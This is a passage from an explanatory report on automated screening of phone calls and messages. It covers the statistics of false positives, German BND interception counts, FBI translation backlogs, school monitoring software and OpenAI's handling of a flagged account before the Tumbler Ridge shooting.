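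The Department of Investigation concluded that the errors did not appear intentional and affected only a very small percentage of privileged communications. It based the percentage on 322 of more than 270,000 listed numbers, or about 0.1%, but the share of calls affected could be different. The city had obtained a list of registered lawyers with hundreds of thousands of numbers, which Securus set to private whether or not the lawyers had clients in jail. If those numbers were part of the 270,000, most of the list may never have received a call from a detainee. The errors should be measured against all calls from detainees to their lawyers, but the department did not give that total.

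The problem may also have begun before 2020. The jail authority's general counsel told the city council that there was no evidence of earlier recordings, and that defenders would presumably have complained if prosecutors had disclosed any. But disclosure would not have alerted defenders to recordings that prosecutors never obtained or never handed over.

Securus now sets every listed number to private for all the city's jails, and lawyers can check their numbers on a public website. A second employee checks a random 20% of new entries. This should catch a wrong setting that affects a whole batch, but it would miss a single mistyped number four times out of five. Securus skipped this check for the list of registered lawyers because the list was too long. Setting lawyers' numbers to private also cannot protect a call in which a relative answers and then connects the lawyer, because the prisoner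 has dialled the relative's number.

A wrongly recorded legal call does limited harm if nobody plays it, but software that transcribes every recording makes the conversation searchable. A search for "lawyer" would be especially likely to find it. If such calls remain in a company's archive, they could also end up in the training data for its models.

### Who pays

In most prisons and jails, prisoners and their families pay for calls by the minute, so the price can include the cost of surveillance. New York City, which once took 81% of the fees detainees paid, has made jail calls free and pays Securus $3 million a year.

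The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits the price of prison and jail calls. It calculates a lower and an upper estimate of the cost per minute and chooses a cap between them. In 2024, it left five of seven categories of security costs out of the lower estimate. It set the cap at 6 cents a minute for prisons and large jails, down from 14 and 16 cents, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *FCC postpones its groundbreaking 2024 rules*. Under new leadership, the agency postponed those caps and then replaced them. The FCC's *Incarcerated People's Communication Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act* (2025) counts all seven categories, including recording, call monitoring and voice biometrics. Companies had reported $569.9 million in security costs, 34.4% of their total reported costs.

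Companies had to comply with the new price limits by April 6, 2026. Prison Phone Justice reports that the limits are 11 cents a minute at most prisons and 10 to 19 cents at jails. A 15-minute call from a prison can therefore cost $1.65, up from 90 cents under the 2024 rule. Security costs account for only part of the rise, because the FCC also added up to 2 cents a minute for the facilities' own expenses, stopped counting free minutes in its calculation and allowed for inflation.

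The FCC justified the change partly by citing the poor quality of its data. Companies had sorted their security costs inconsistently, and the agency could not separate the costs necessary for phone service from those that mainly served the police. It decided to count all of these costs until it had better data, which rewards companies for unclear accounts. The FCC also relied on companies' reports that some jails had given up security tools or phone service because of the 2024 caps. One provider said it had stopped serving four small jails in Arizona and New Mexico. Prison Policy Initiative's *Bowing to pressure from jails and companies, FCC raises phone rate caps* objects that neither the companies nor the agency has published data to support their claims about the cost of monitoring.

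The rule does not single out AI. Its caps are based on a 2023 data collection, so they probably reflect little of what Securus has spent on its model since then. But the caps are based on industry averages, and a company may spend the revenue as it likes. When the FCC postponed the 2024 caps, its chairman, Brendan Carr, wrote that the agency's actions could lead to broader use of safety tools that include advanced AI.

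Four advocacy groups and one phone company challenged the 2025 order in five courts (FCC, *Notice of Multicircuit Petitions for Review*, 2025). One of the groups, Direct Action for Rights and Equality, argues that callers should not have to pay for security measures that the phone service does not need. In April 2026, the Pennsylvania Prison Society (2026) reported that the cases would move to the federal appeals court for the First Circuit. In October, UCC Media Justice, another challenger, welcomed a ruling by that court that upheld most of the 2024 order. By then the FCC had largely repealed that order, and the ruling did not settle the challenges to the higher caps.

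## Why most flagged conversations are irrelevant

Staff in Suffolk County's jails wrote one intelligence report for about every 26,000 calls their software screened. If relevant calls are anywhere near that rare, even an accurate machine will flag mostly irrelevant ones, because a low error rate across millions of irrelevant calls still produces more false positives than there are relevant calls to find.

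### The base-rate formula

If an agency screens N calls, the definitions of base rate, recall and false-positive rate give the numbers of relevant and irrelevant calls that the machine flags:

relevant calls flagged = N × base rate × recall

false positives = N × (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two. N cancels out, which leaves:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

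For example, an agency might screen 10 million calls, of which 100 are relevant. Its machine has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which would be a very good result for most of the speech technology described so far. It flags 90 of the relevant calls and 1% of the 9,999,900 irrelevant ones, or 99,999. Only 90 of the 100,089 flagged calls are relevant, a precision of 0.09%. Staff would have to listen to about 1,100 flagged calls for each relevant one.

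The flag is still informative. Recall divided by the false-positive rate is 90, and this ratio works like the likelihood ratio in voice comparison: a flag multiplies the odds that a call is relevant by 90. But the odds were only about 1 to 100,000 beforehand, so they rise to 90 to 100,000. The same machine gives very different results on other collections of calls:

| Relevant calls before screening | Precision of the flags |
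|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% |

A vendor could therefore truthfully report that 96% of its product's flags were correct in a test on suspects' telephones, but if a buyer installed the same product on an international cable, more than 99.9% of its flags would be wrong.

Even if the machine in the example found all 100 relevant calls, its precision would rise only from 0.09% to 0.10%. To make half of its flags correct at 90% recall, the developers would have to reduce its false-positive rate to about nine in a million.

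Such a low rate is also hard to verify. By a standard statistical rule, a test with no errors in n attempts gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a machine's false-positive rate was below nine in a million would therefore require testing it on about 333,000 irrelevant calls, even if it flagged none of them. People would have to check that the test calls were irrelevant, and the calls would have to resemble those on the network the agency monitors.

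### Adding a second filter

One remedy is to pass the flagged calls through a second filter. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it keeps 81 of the 90 relevant calls (90%) and 1,000 of the 100,000 false positives (1%), raising precision from 0.09% to 7.5%. A third such filter would leave about 73 relevant calls and 10 false positives, a precision of 88%. But each filter also discards some relevant calls, so total misses rise from 10 after the first to 19 after the second and about 27 after the third.

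In practice, two filters rarely make independent mistakes. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 false positives are conversations about a bombing in the news, and that the second filter flags all of those along with 1% of the other 90,000. It then leaves 10,900 false positives instead of the 1,000 an independent filter would leave, and precision is 0.7% instead of 7.5%. Its false-positive rate over all 10 million calls could still be the advertised 1%, because it makes no more mistakes overall, but more of them fall on calls the first filter has already flagged.

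Filters that read the same transcript are especially likely to make the same mistakes. If the speech recogniser writes "bomb" where nobody said it, a keyword search and a program that scores whole conversations may both flag the call. Combining a telephone number with a voice match should give more independent evidence, because a bad line can cause errors in the voice match but does not change the number. An agency can measure how often two filters make the same mistakes by testing the second on calls that the first has flagged, since a test on ordinary calls would not show the overlap.

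One advantage of correlation is that more than 81 relevant calls survive, up to the full 90, if the same ones are easy for both filters to recognise. But the first filter discards the relevant calls that are hard to recognise, and adding more filters cannot recover them.

### German interception counts

German figures allow a rough test of this arithmetic. A law called the G 10 lets the BND search international traffic, including messages to and from people in Germany, for terms connected with specific dangers such as terrorism. The BND may monitor at most 20% of a transmission route's capacity. A parliamentary oversight panel publishes yearly counts of what the search terms picked out. These counts should not be combined with figures from the BND's separate surveillance of foreigners abroad, in which staff forwarded 260 items a day.

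The counts for 2010 became the subject of a lawsuit, and Germany's federal administrative court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, in *Rechtsschutz gegen Anordnung einer strategischen Beschränkung des Telekommunikationsverkehrs durch den Bundesnachrichtendienst* (2014), set them out in detail:

| Danger | Communications matching a search term | Relevant | Type of relevant item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 10,213,329 | 29 | 17 from web forums, 7 metadata records, 5 voice calls |
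| Proliferation and conventional arms | 27,079,533 | 180 | 94 faxes, 74 voice calls, 12 emails |
| People smuggling | 45,655 | 4 | 4 voice calls |
| Total | 37,338,517 | 213 | |

Only about one match in 175,000 was relevant, a precision of 0.0006%. That is about 150 times worse than in the worked example.

This figure mostly reflects email. In the terrorism and smuggling categories, email accounted for 10,254,124 matches, more than 99.9% of the total, and none of them was relevant. The remaining 4,860 matches, which included voice calls, produced 33 relevant items, or about one in 150. The court gave no such breakdown for proliferation, the largest category, but email probably dominated there too. Across all three categories, staff found 83 relevant voice calls and only 12 relevant emails. The 37 million matches are therefore poor evidence about the screening of speech. The BND probably selected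 most of its calls by telephone number, since it had not been searching speech for words in 2001.

The oversight panel attributed part of the problem to spam. Some search terms were common words or words from current events, which also appear in junk mail. Spam is an extreme case of correlated errors, because a term that matches one junk message also matches every copy of it. Between 2009 and 2010, the number of matches rose more than fivefold from 6,841,725, while the number of relevant items fell from 278 to 213.

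The plaintiff, a lawyer who often emailed clients and colleagues abroad, argued that neither spam nor a longer list of search terms could explain such an increase. He said the BND must have expanded its technical capacity, used very common words, or both. The search terms are secret, and the court dismissed his case without settling the question. Spam and common words lower precision by raising the false-positive rate, while extra capacity may lower it by bringing in traffic with a lower base rate.

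People also probably did not look at all 37 million items. At ten seconds each, that would have taken about 104,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 65 people. Software probably discarded most of the spam first. If so, the share of relevant items among those that people reviewed was much higher than 0.0006%, but the published counts do not include how many items people reviewed.

### From 37 million matches to 157

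The number of matches later fell sharply. The figures for 2013 and 2014 come from the oversight panel, the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium, in its *Bericht gemäß § 14 Absatz 1 Satz 2 des Gesetzes* (2016), and those for 2021 come from a Deutscher Bundestag paper. The panel's *Bericht über die Durchführung des Gesetzes* (2024) covers 2022. For 2024, the journalist Krempl (2026) summarised the panel's latest report in *Spyware, Suchbegriffe und Catcher*.

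| Year | Communications selected | Result | Result as a share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 6,841,725 | 278 relevant | 0.004% |
| 2010 | 37,338,517 | 213 relevant | 0.0006% |
| 2013 | 15,401 | 118 relevant | 0.8% |
| 2014 | 25,209 | 65 relevant | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 691 | 59 reports | 8.5% |
| 2022 | 543 | 22 reports | 4.1% |
| 2024 | 157 | 23 relevant | 14.6% |

The last column does not measure precision consistently across years. The figures for 2021 and 2022 count reports that the BND wrote. One report may draw on several communications, and a relevant communication may lead to no report. In 2024 the number of reports and the number of relevant communications seem to be the same, because Krempl describes the 23 relevant items as having been processed by the BND as official reports.

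The items in the second column vary too. In 2014, they included calls, emails, faxes, telexes, text messages and traffic data, which record that a communication took place but not its content. Matches in the terrorism category rose from 906 in 2013 to 14,604 in 2014, of which 13,329 were text messages. Relevant items fell only from 73 to 63. Precision therefore dropped from 8% to 0.4%, but the selection of telephone calls may not have become any worse.

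The 2014 total included 747 voice matches. The panel did not report how many of the 65 relevant items were calls, but even if all of them were, fewer than 9% of the voice matches were relevant. The true figure could be much lower.

One likely reason for the long decline is that the BND used fewer and narrower search terms. In the first half of 2014, it had 11,670 terms for proliferation, including 1,432 content terms. In the second half, it had 2,087, all of them identifiers. But the number of matches had already collapsed by 2013, so the 2014 cut can't explain most of the fall. Better spam filtering could have contributed. By 2024, the BND was using just over 500 terms in each half of the year, down from more than 7,600 in the first half of 2017.

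Between 2010 and 2024, the number of communications the BND selected fell by a factor of more than 200,000, while the number of relevant ones fell by a factor of nine. Staff wasted far less effort on irrelevant material in 2024. The BND may have found fewer relevant communications because there were fewer to find, because more of them were encrypted, or because the narrower search terms missed some that the old ones would have caught. These explanations have very different implications for recall, and the counts are not enough to tell which apply.

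Members of the Left party asked how many of the communications selected in 2022 and 2023 were relevant, years the oversight panel had covered in Bundestag papers 20/14200 and 21/3060. The Bundesregierung refused to answer in its July 2026 reply, *Informationsumfang im Berichtswesen zu Eingriffen der Nachrichtendienste in die Grundrechte* (2026). It argued that the figures could reveal the services' methods, but confirmed that the panel receives them in confidential half-yearly reports. By October, the same kind of figure for 2024 was public. The older figures seem unlikely to reveal much more about the BND's methods than the newer one.

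### Wiretaps on suspects

American wiretaps have a much higher base rate because each tap starts from a suspect. In the US courts' annual wiretap reports from around 2010, prosecutors estimated that, on average, roughly a fifth to a quarter of intercepted communications were incriminating.

American wiretaps yielded about one incriminating item in four or five before any software ranked or selected the communications, while German search terms yielded one relevant communication in 175,000. If a fifth of the calls screened by the machine in the worked example were relevant, about 96% of its flags would be correct. A screening system's usefulness can therefore depend mostly on whose calls it screens.

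The comparison is only approximate. "Incriminating" is narrower than "relevant to intelligence", since a harmless call that reveals where a suspect lives may be useful to an intelligence agency. Prosecutors also make the estimates themselves, and some never report any.

The method of averaging matters as well. If one wiretap intercepts 100 calls, 50 of them incriminating, and another intercepts 300,000 messages, 3,000 of them incriminating, the two shares are 50% and 1%. They average 25.5%, but only about 1% of all the communications are incriminating. This can happen in practice, since a single tap can now pick up more than 300,000 messages. Even so, a figure of a fifth to a quarter implies that most of what investigators intercept on a suspect's telephone has nothing to do with a crime.

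### When one find justifies many false positives

Low precision does not by itself make screening a bad idea. In the worked example, staff have to listen to about 1,100 calls to find one that is relevant. At three minutes each, that takes 56 hours, which is very little if the call exposes a planned bombing. Defenders of mass screening can reasonably argue that the value of a rare success outweighs the cost of many failures. For the argument to work, this must be true:

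precision × value of a relevant call > cost of examining one flagged call

At a precision of 0.09%, staff examine about 1,100 flagged calls for each relevant one. Examining them is worthwhile only if finding that one call justifies both the wages and the intrusion on people whose calls staff hear for no good reason.

This condition should hold for the least promising calls that the machine flags, not only on average. Suppose there are 100 relevant calls, and a strict threshold finds 80 of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That produces about 10,000 false positives, or 125 for each relevant call found. Lowering the threshold to find 90 of the relevant calls adds 90,000 false positives, or 9,000 for each of the 10 extra relevant calls, even though the average across all flagged calls is only about 1,100 per relevant call. An impressive success among the first 80 calls would not justify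 the lower threshold, because the stricter one would have found that call too.

False positives can also cause misses. If the 10 million calls in the example are one day's traffic, listening to all the flagged calls would take about 5,000 hours, or more than 600 people working eight-hour days. An agency with 60 listeners could get through only a tenth of the flagged calls. If it chose those at random, it would find about 9 of the 100 relevant calls, reducing effective recall from 90% to 9%. Ranking the flagged calls would help only if the scores separated relevant calls from the false positives that most resemble them.

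The value of a relevant call is the hardest part of the case for screening to establish. Most relevant calls do not reveal an attack. In Germany, 180 of the 213 relevant items in 2010 concerned proliferation and conventional arms, as did 45 of the 59 reports in 2021. Only four of the 2021 reports were about terrorism. The case for screening therefore has to rest mainly on what the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, learned about the arms trade, which may well be valuable but is not the example people usually have in mind.

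An evaluator would also have to know what happened next, and whether the agency would have learned the same thing another way. Public records show that in 2021 the BND passed personal data from this kind of surveillance to other German authorities in five cases. The other reports may still have been useful, because a foreign intelligence service also writes reports to inform its own government. But there is no public count of the reports that changed a decision, and the government refused to reveal how often information from 2022 and 2023 went to prosecutors.

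The harm from false positives is also hard to measure. The BND must in principle notify people whose communications it selects, unless it deletes the data immediately, as it must with irrelevant material, so people affected by a false positive normally never find out. Even when the BND keeps the data, it rarely notifies anyone. In 2022, the commission that approves the surveillance considered notifying 16 people, and only four were told. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the intrusion did no harm.

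Screening is easiest to defend when the danger is specific and serious. If someone has kidnapped a German abroad, the law allows the BND to exceed the usual limit of 20% of a route's capacity and to search for the victim's telephone number, provided two thirds of the oversight panel's members agree. In 2021, the BND used eight search terms in one such case and wrote no reports. In 2022, it used 43 terms in five cases and wrote two. These searches can fail too, but the BND knows whom it is trying to save and can check afterwards whether the information helped free that person.

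## What happens after a conversation is flagged

A flag is useful only if someone reads or hears the conversation in time, judges it correctly and acts. Some relevant conversations drop out at each step, and the losses multiply:

relevant conversations acted on = relevant conversations × recall × share reviewed in time × share judged correctly

Suppose there are 100 relevant calls and the machine flags 90. If staff review three quarters of those in time and recognise 80% of the ones they hear as relevant, they act on 54. Flagging all 100 calls would raise that only to 60, while reviewing every flagged call in time would raise it to 72. Accuracy tests of screening software measure only the flagging step.

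### Recordings waiting for a listener

On September 10, 2001, the NSA intercepted two messages in Arabic suggesting that something would happen the next day. It translated them on September 12. Neither message specified a place or method, so a faster translation might not have prevented the attacks. But the delay occurred after the agency had collected the messages.

The FBI, which wiretaps terrorism and espionage suspects inside the United States, had the same problem on a much larger scale. According to The Washington Times (2004), the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (2004) found that the FBI had failed to translate nearly 500,000 hours of intercepted audio since the September 11 attacks, despite huge increases in money and staff. Some al-Qaeda recordings had missed the 12-hour limit for review set by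 the FBI's director, Robert Mueller. Recording systems automatically deleted old files when they filled up, and three of the eight offices that the auditors tested may have lost al-Qaeda recordings before a linguist had reviewed them.

A year later, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005) noted that the FBI's quarterly surveys of its offices did not specifically report the backlog or separate counterterrorism recordings from counterintelligence ones. The FBI's *Press Response Regarding OIG Audit on Language Services* (2005) emphasised a more favourable finding, that none of the unreviewed counterterrorism audio in March 2005 came from the highest-priority cases. This is a reasonable defence, since an agency with too few listeners should start with the most important cases. But the agency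 sets those priorities before anyone has heard the recordings, so an important call on a low-priority line can wait a long time.

The FBI's backlog of unreviewed recordings persisted. *FBI's lack of translators*, the translation company Transpanish's summary of the inspector general's 2009 audit, reports that the FBI had not reviewed about 25% of the 4.8 million hours of audio it collected between fiscal years 2003 and 2008. Those 1.2 million hours would take one person about 600 years of full-time listening. The FBI had also not reviewed 31% of about 46 million electronic files, though it had collected most of the unreviewed files in the final year and might still have reviewed them later. The inspector general blamed slow hiring of linguists. Benton Institute's *FBI Slow to Review Intercepted Communications* notes that the lack of translators was only part of the reason, and that some of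 the unreviewed audio was in English.

One graphics processor running a fast English recogniser can now transcribe 24,000 hours of audio a day. At that rate, a backlog of 1.2 million hours would take 50 days. Deciding what the calls mean is harder. According to the inspector general's 2005 follow-up audit, linguists had to recognise coded words and cryptic hints, because the speakers might suspect that someone was listening. A transcript makes it easier to find a call, but a reviewer who doesn't know the speakers may still overlook its importance.

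### Tips from Stellar Wind

After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect international communications and Americans' call records without court orders. The programme, code-named Stellar Wind, sent the FBI tips that were mostly telephone numbers linked to suspects through call records. The tips are therefore mainly evidence about screening by identifiers such as phone numbers.

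The New York Times reported in January 2006 that hundreds of FBI agents had been checking thousands of tips a month from the NSA. The agents often did not know why the NSA considered a number suspicious, and they could not use the information in court. The rules also did not make clear what kind of investigation agents could open on so little evidence. The Justice Department responded by creating a new category called an assessment, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report shows doubts about value of NSA*, an article on a report by several agencies' inspectors general.

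The FBI's lawyers twice reviewed what had come of the programme's tips. In 2004 they sampled tips from its first years and found that only 1.2% had made a "significant contribution", which meant helping to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected terrorist or develop an informant. The second review covered every tip from the programme's wiretapping component between August 2004 and January 2006. None had been useful to the FBI's counterterrorism work.

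These are among the few official figures on what flags eventually led to, but there is no obvious standard to judge them by. Ordinary tips also have a low yield. Johnson's *IG Says FBI Terrorism Tracking System Better, But Still Needs To Improve* reports that the FBI recorded 108,000 threats and suspicious incidents from all sources between July 2004 and November 2007. Agents opened 600 criminal investigations as a result, a rate of about 0.6%. Opening an investigation is different from making a significant contribution, so the two rates cannot show which source was better. They suggest, however, that the 1.2% partly reflects how rare terrorists are, and not only how the NSA chose its numbers.

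FBI officials still called the programme useful, GantNews reported. Mueller was more careful. In a passage of the inspectors general's report quoted by the blogger emptywheel, he said it is very hard to measure an intelligence programme's value without "tagging" its leads so that someone can later trace their role in each investigation. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, told the inspectors general that the programme had helped show that terrorists were not embedded in the United States to the extent people had feared. A search that finds nothing supports this conclusion only if it would probably have found terrorists who were there, so Hayden's argument depends on the programme's recall, which neither review measured.

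The FBI tried to handle the tips better. The acting head of the responsible unit evaluated the FBI's response to them, and the bureau assigned staff to the NSA full time (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2009).

The FBI still uses assessments, although Stellar Wind has ended. Agents can open one without specific facts pointing to a crime or threat, provided they have an authorised purpose and a defined objective. *Oversight Efforts of Opening and Conducting Assessments Should be Strengthened* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, counted about 127,000 assessments that the FBI opened and closed between 2018 and 2024. About 14% of those classed as Type I and II became investigations. These assessments can start from any kind of lead, so that percentage does not measure the accuracy of machine flags. But the total shows how many people an agency can look into when its rules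 let it act on a weak tip.

### Alerts from students' messages

The best public counts of false alarms after human review come from American schools, though they cover text rather than speech. Thousands of school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others.

Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them nonissues, including over 200 caused by homework, according to the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). The software flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also removed a photography class's pictures as suspected nudity, and students had to produce their own copies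 to show it was wrong. The district later adjusted the settings.

The precision of about one third, though much higher than the German interception figures, reflects human review as well as the software. Gaggle says that trained safety staff check flagged material for false positives before reporting it to schools. The AI Incident Database notes that students suing the Lawrence district allege that outside contractors do this work. In either case, the 1,200 alerts had already passed a first human review. The software's own precision was presumably lower, but there is no public figure for it, and Lurye reports that companies keep their false-alert rates private. An "issue" is also a much broader category than a planned attack.

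False alarms can reach a large share of the people under surveillance. In one year, Gaggle alerts concerned nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district's enrolment. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that the share was about one in four at the district's arts school. The principal's office there called in one pupil over a short story with a mildly violent scene. A counsellor at another school saw some benefit even in less serious alerts, because they gave her a reason to meet students she didn't know. Such alerts may be useful in this way when they lead to a conversation with a counsellor.

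The consequences were much worse for a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee. In August 2023, classmates teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her and did not let her parents speak to her until the next day. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

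Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended, to find early warning signs and intervene before a problem reached the police. "I wish that was treated as a teachable moment," he told the Associated Press. Amy Bennett, chief of staff at Lightspeed's maker, said its software helps understaffed schools to be "proactive rather than punitive". But vendors do not control what happens after an alert. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which gives schools little chance to review whether a message is a joke or a threat.

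An official response to a flag also doesn't prove that the flag was right. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for mental health evaluation. Some of those children may have been in serious danger, while others may have gone through a frightening examination because of something they wrote carelessly, so the number of hospitalisations doesn't show how many alerts were right.

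Officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If so, many parents would probably accept a few hundred mistaken alerts about homework. But fewer false alarms would not answer the students' lawsuit, which objects to the scanning itself. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* describes the suit as claiming that the district searches everyone's expression without suspicion.

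### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Reviewers can also decide not to escalate a flag that should have gone further. In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for activity involving gun violence. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to a Canadian minister that human reviewers then considered whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

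On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI learned only afterwards that she had opened a second account, which its system for detecting returning users had missed.

Accounts differ on who made the decision in 2025 and why. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, writes that some OpenAI employees saw a potential for real violence and urged the company to alert the police. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports on 30 complaints by people who were present at the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the safety team's recommendation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the head of global affairs was involved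 or that public relations played any part. British Columbia has also sued, seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles such conversations, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

The Korean lawyer 정 (2026) writes in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데* that OpenAI admits it banned the account and told nobody. The plaintiffs still have to prove how specific the conversations were, who decided against a referral and whether the police could have prevented the killings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police, but an apology does not establish legal liability.

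The machine flagged the first account eight months before the attack, so the failure, if it was one, came during or after human review. A more sensitive detector would have made no difference to that account.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the account under the new rules. Global News asked when the rules had changed and got no answer. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

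OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) sets out the company's current procedure. Automated tools, including models that reason about a conversation, flag accounts. Trained staff read the flagged material in context, then dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. A smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

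This procedure depends on having enough reviewers. OpenAI's earlier description, *Helping people when they need it most*, referred to a "small team" that could ban accounts. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. The FBI's linguists had a similar problem keeping up.

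The new criteria should catch more people like Van Rootselaar, but they will also send the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. Judging the old threshold fairly would require knowing how many other users OpenAI banned after similar conversations and how many of them later attacked someone. Failing to report them would look reckless if one in ten did, but would be much harder to criticise without hindsight if one in 10,000 did. OpenAI has not published these numbers.

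OpenAI has published one count of its referrals to law enforcement. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure and did not state how many referrals led to arrests or charges. One of the two cases OpenAI cited in support concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI passed on only his queries, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked part of the context that OpenAI considers essential for its own reviewers. The company plans to publish a safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to including error rates.

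Companies also have an incentive to refer too many people. A missed attacker can lead to dozens of lawsuits, while a person the police question needlessly may never learn which company reported them. 정 points out that a company that screens conversations may bear more responsibility than one that never looks. This could encourage companies to report defensively or to screen less.

### Automation bias

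People who review flags are supposed to correct the machine's mistakes, but they may also adopt them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid even when other evidence contradicts it. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had only the instruments to monitor, while others also had a computer that alerted them to important events. The computer was very reliable but not perfect.

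When the computer failed to announce an event, participants using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for participants who handled the same events without a computer. Participants also followed the computer's wrong recommendations, although their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted those recommendations.

Screening can produce both kinds of error. Analysts who expect software to find the important calls may stop searching for others. A reviewer who opens a transcript labelled "possible threat" may read an ambiguous remark as a threat. The experiment cannot show how often analysts make these errors, because its participants had to handle several tasks at once, while an analyst can usually replay a call. The risk is probably greatest when reviewers are in a hurry and see only the machine's transcript or summary.

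Frequent false positives can instead lead reviewers to dismiss flagged calls. If only 0.09% of flagged calls are relevant, as in the earlier example, a reviewer who dismisses every one without listening will be right 99.91% of the time but miss every relevant call. An agency therefore cannot judge its reviewers by how often they are right. It could mix calls that experts know to be relevant into the queue and count how many the reviewers recognise. To measure automation bias, it could give two groups of reviewers the same calls and hide the machine's label from one group.

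### Random audits of unflagged conversations

None of these reviews reveals what the machine failed to flag. As with jail calls, auditors can estimate that from a random sample of unflagged conversations. If U is the number of unflagged conversations, n is the size of the sample and k is the number of relevant conversations in it, then:

estimated misses = U × k / n

estimated recall = relevant flagged / (relevant flagged + estimated misses)

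Suppose an agency screens a million calls. The machine flags 10,000, and staff find that 500 of those are relevant. That leaves 990,000 unflagged calls. If auditors listen to 5,000 of these at random and find two relevant ones, the estimate is 396 misses and a recall of 56%. But two is such a small number that chance could have changed it greatly:

| Unflagged calls sampled | Relevant calls found | Listening time at 3 minutes a call | 95% range for misses | 95% range for recall |
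|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 | 250 hours | 48–1,430 | 26–91% |
| 50,000 | 20 | 2,500 hours | 242–612 | 45–67% |

Only the larger audit could distinguish a very good system from a poor one, but it required more than a year's work by one listener.

To find out whether lowering the threshold would help, auditors can save time by sampling more heavily from calls that scored just below it, where misses are likely to be most common. They have to estimate the misses separately for each range of scores and add them up, or the total will be too high. This method works less well for calls that the machine scored very low. If auditors sampled 1,000 of 950,000 such calls and found nothing, the 950,000 could still include up to about 2,850 relevant calls. These might be conversations in code or in a dialect that the recogniser transcribes badly.

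Lawyers who use software to sort documents for a lawsuit may check a random sample of the rejected documents, which they call an elusion test. Surveillance agencies have less reason to check what their systems reject, because usually no opposing party can demand the result. An audit also takes listeners away from flagged calls, and it can only reveal calls the system missed. The BND deletes unmatched content, so it has nothing left to sample, and on American wiretaps investigators are supposed to stop listening to conversations that turn out to be irrelevant.

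The most serious objection to a random audit is privacy, because it requires people to listen to calls the machine did not flag, nearly all of which will be innocent. An agency could limit the harm by using recordings it already holds, removing names and numbers, and keeping auditors separate from investigators. It would also have to decide in advance what auditors should do if they hear evidence of a murder plot. The intrusion may not be worth the information for a small programme, but an agency that screens millions of conversations without an audit is intruding far more without knowing how much its screening finds.

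Even a well-designed audit will overlook some conversations that the screening should have flagged, because an auditor who hears a single call about a wedding cannot know that the speakers mean a delivery of drugs. Auditors can reduce this problem by checking some calls against what investigators learned later. OpenAI has promised to periodically assess the thresholds its systems use to detect potential violence. To do that properly, it would have to read some conversations that scored below those thresholds.

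## How screening spread to new people and purposes

Once an agency has software that flags conversations and staff who review them, it can use both to screen people and subjects nobody originally had in mind. Critics call this scope creep, which here means extending a screening system to people, purposes or data that its operators' justification did not cover.

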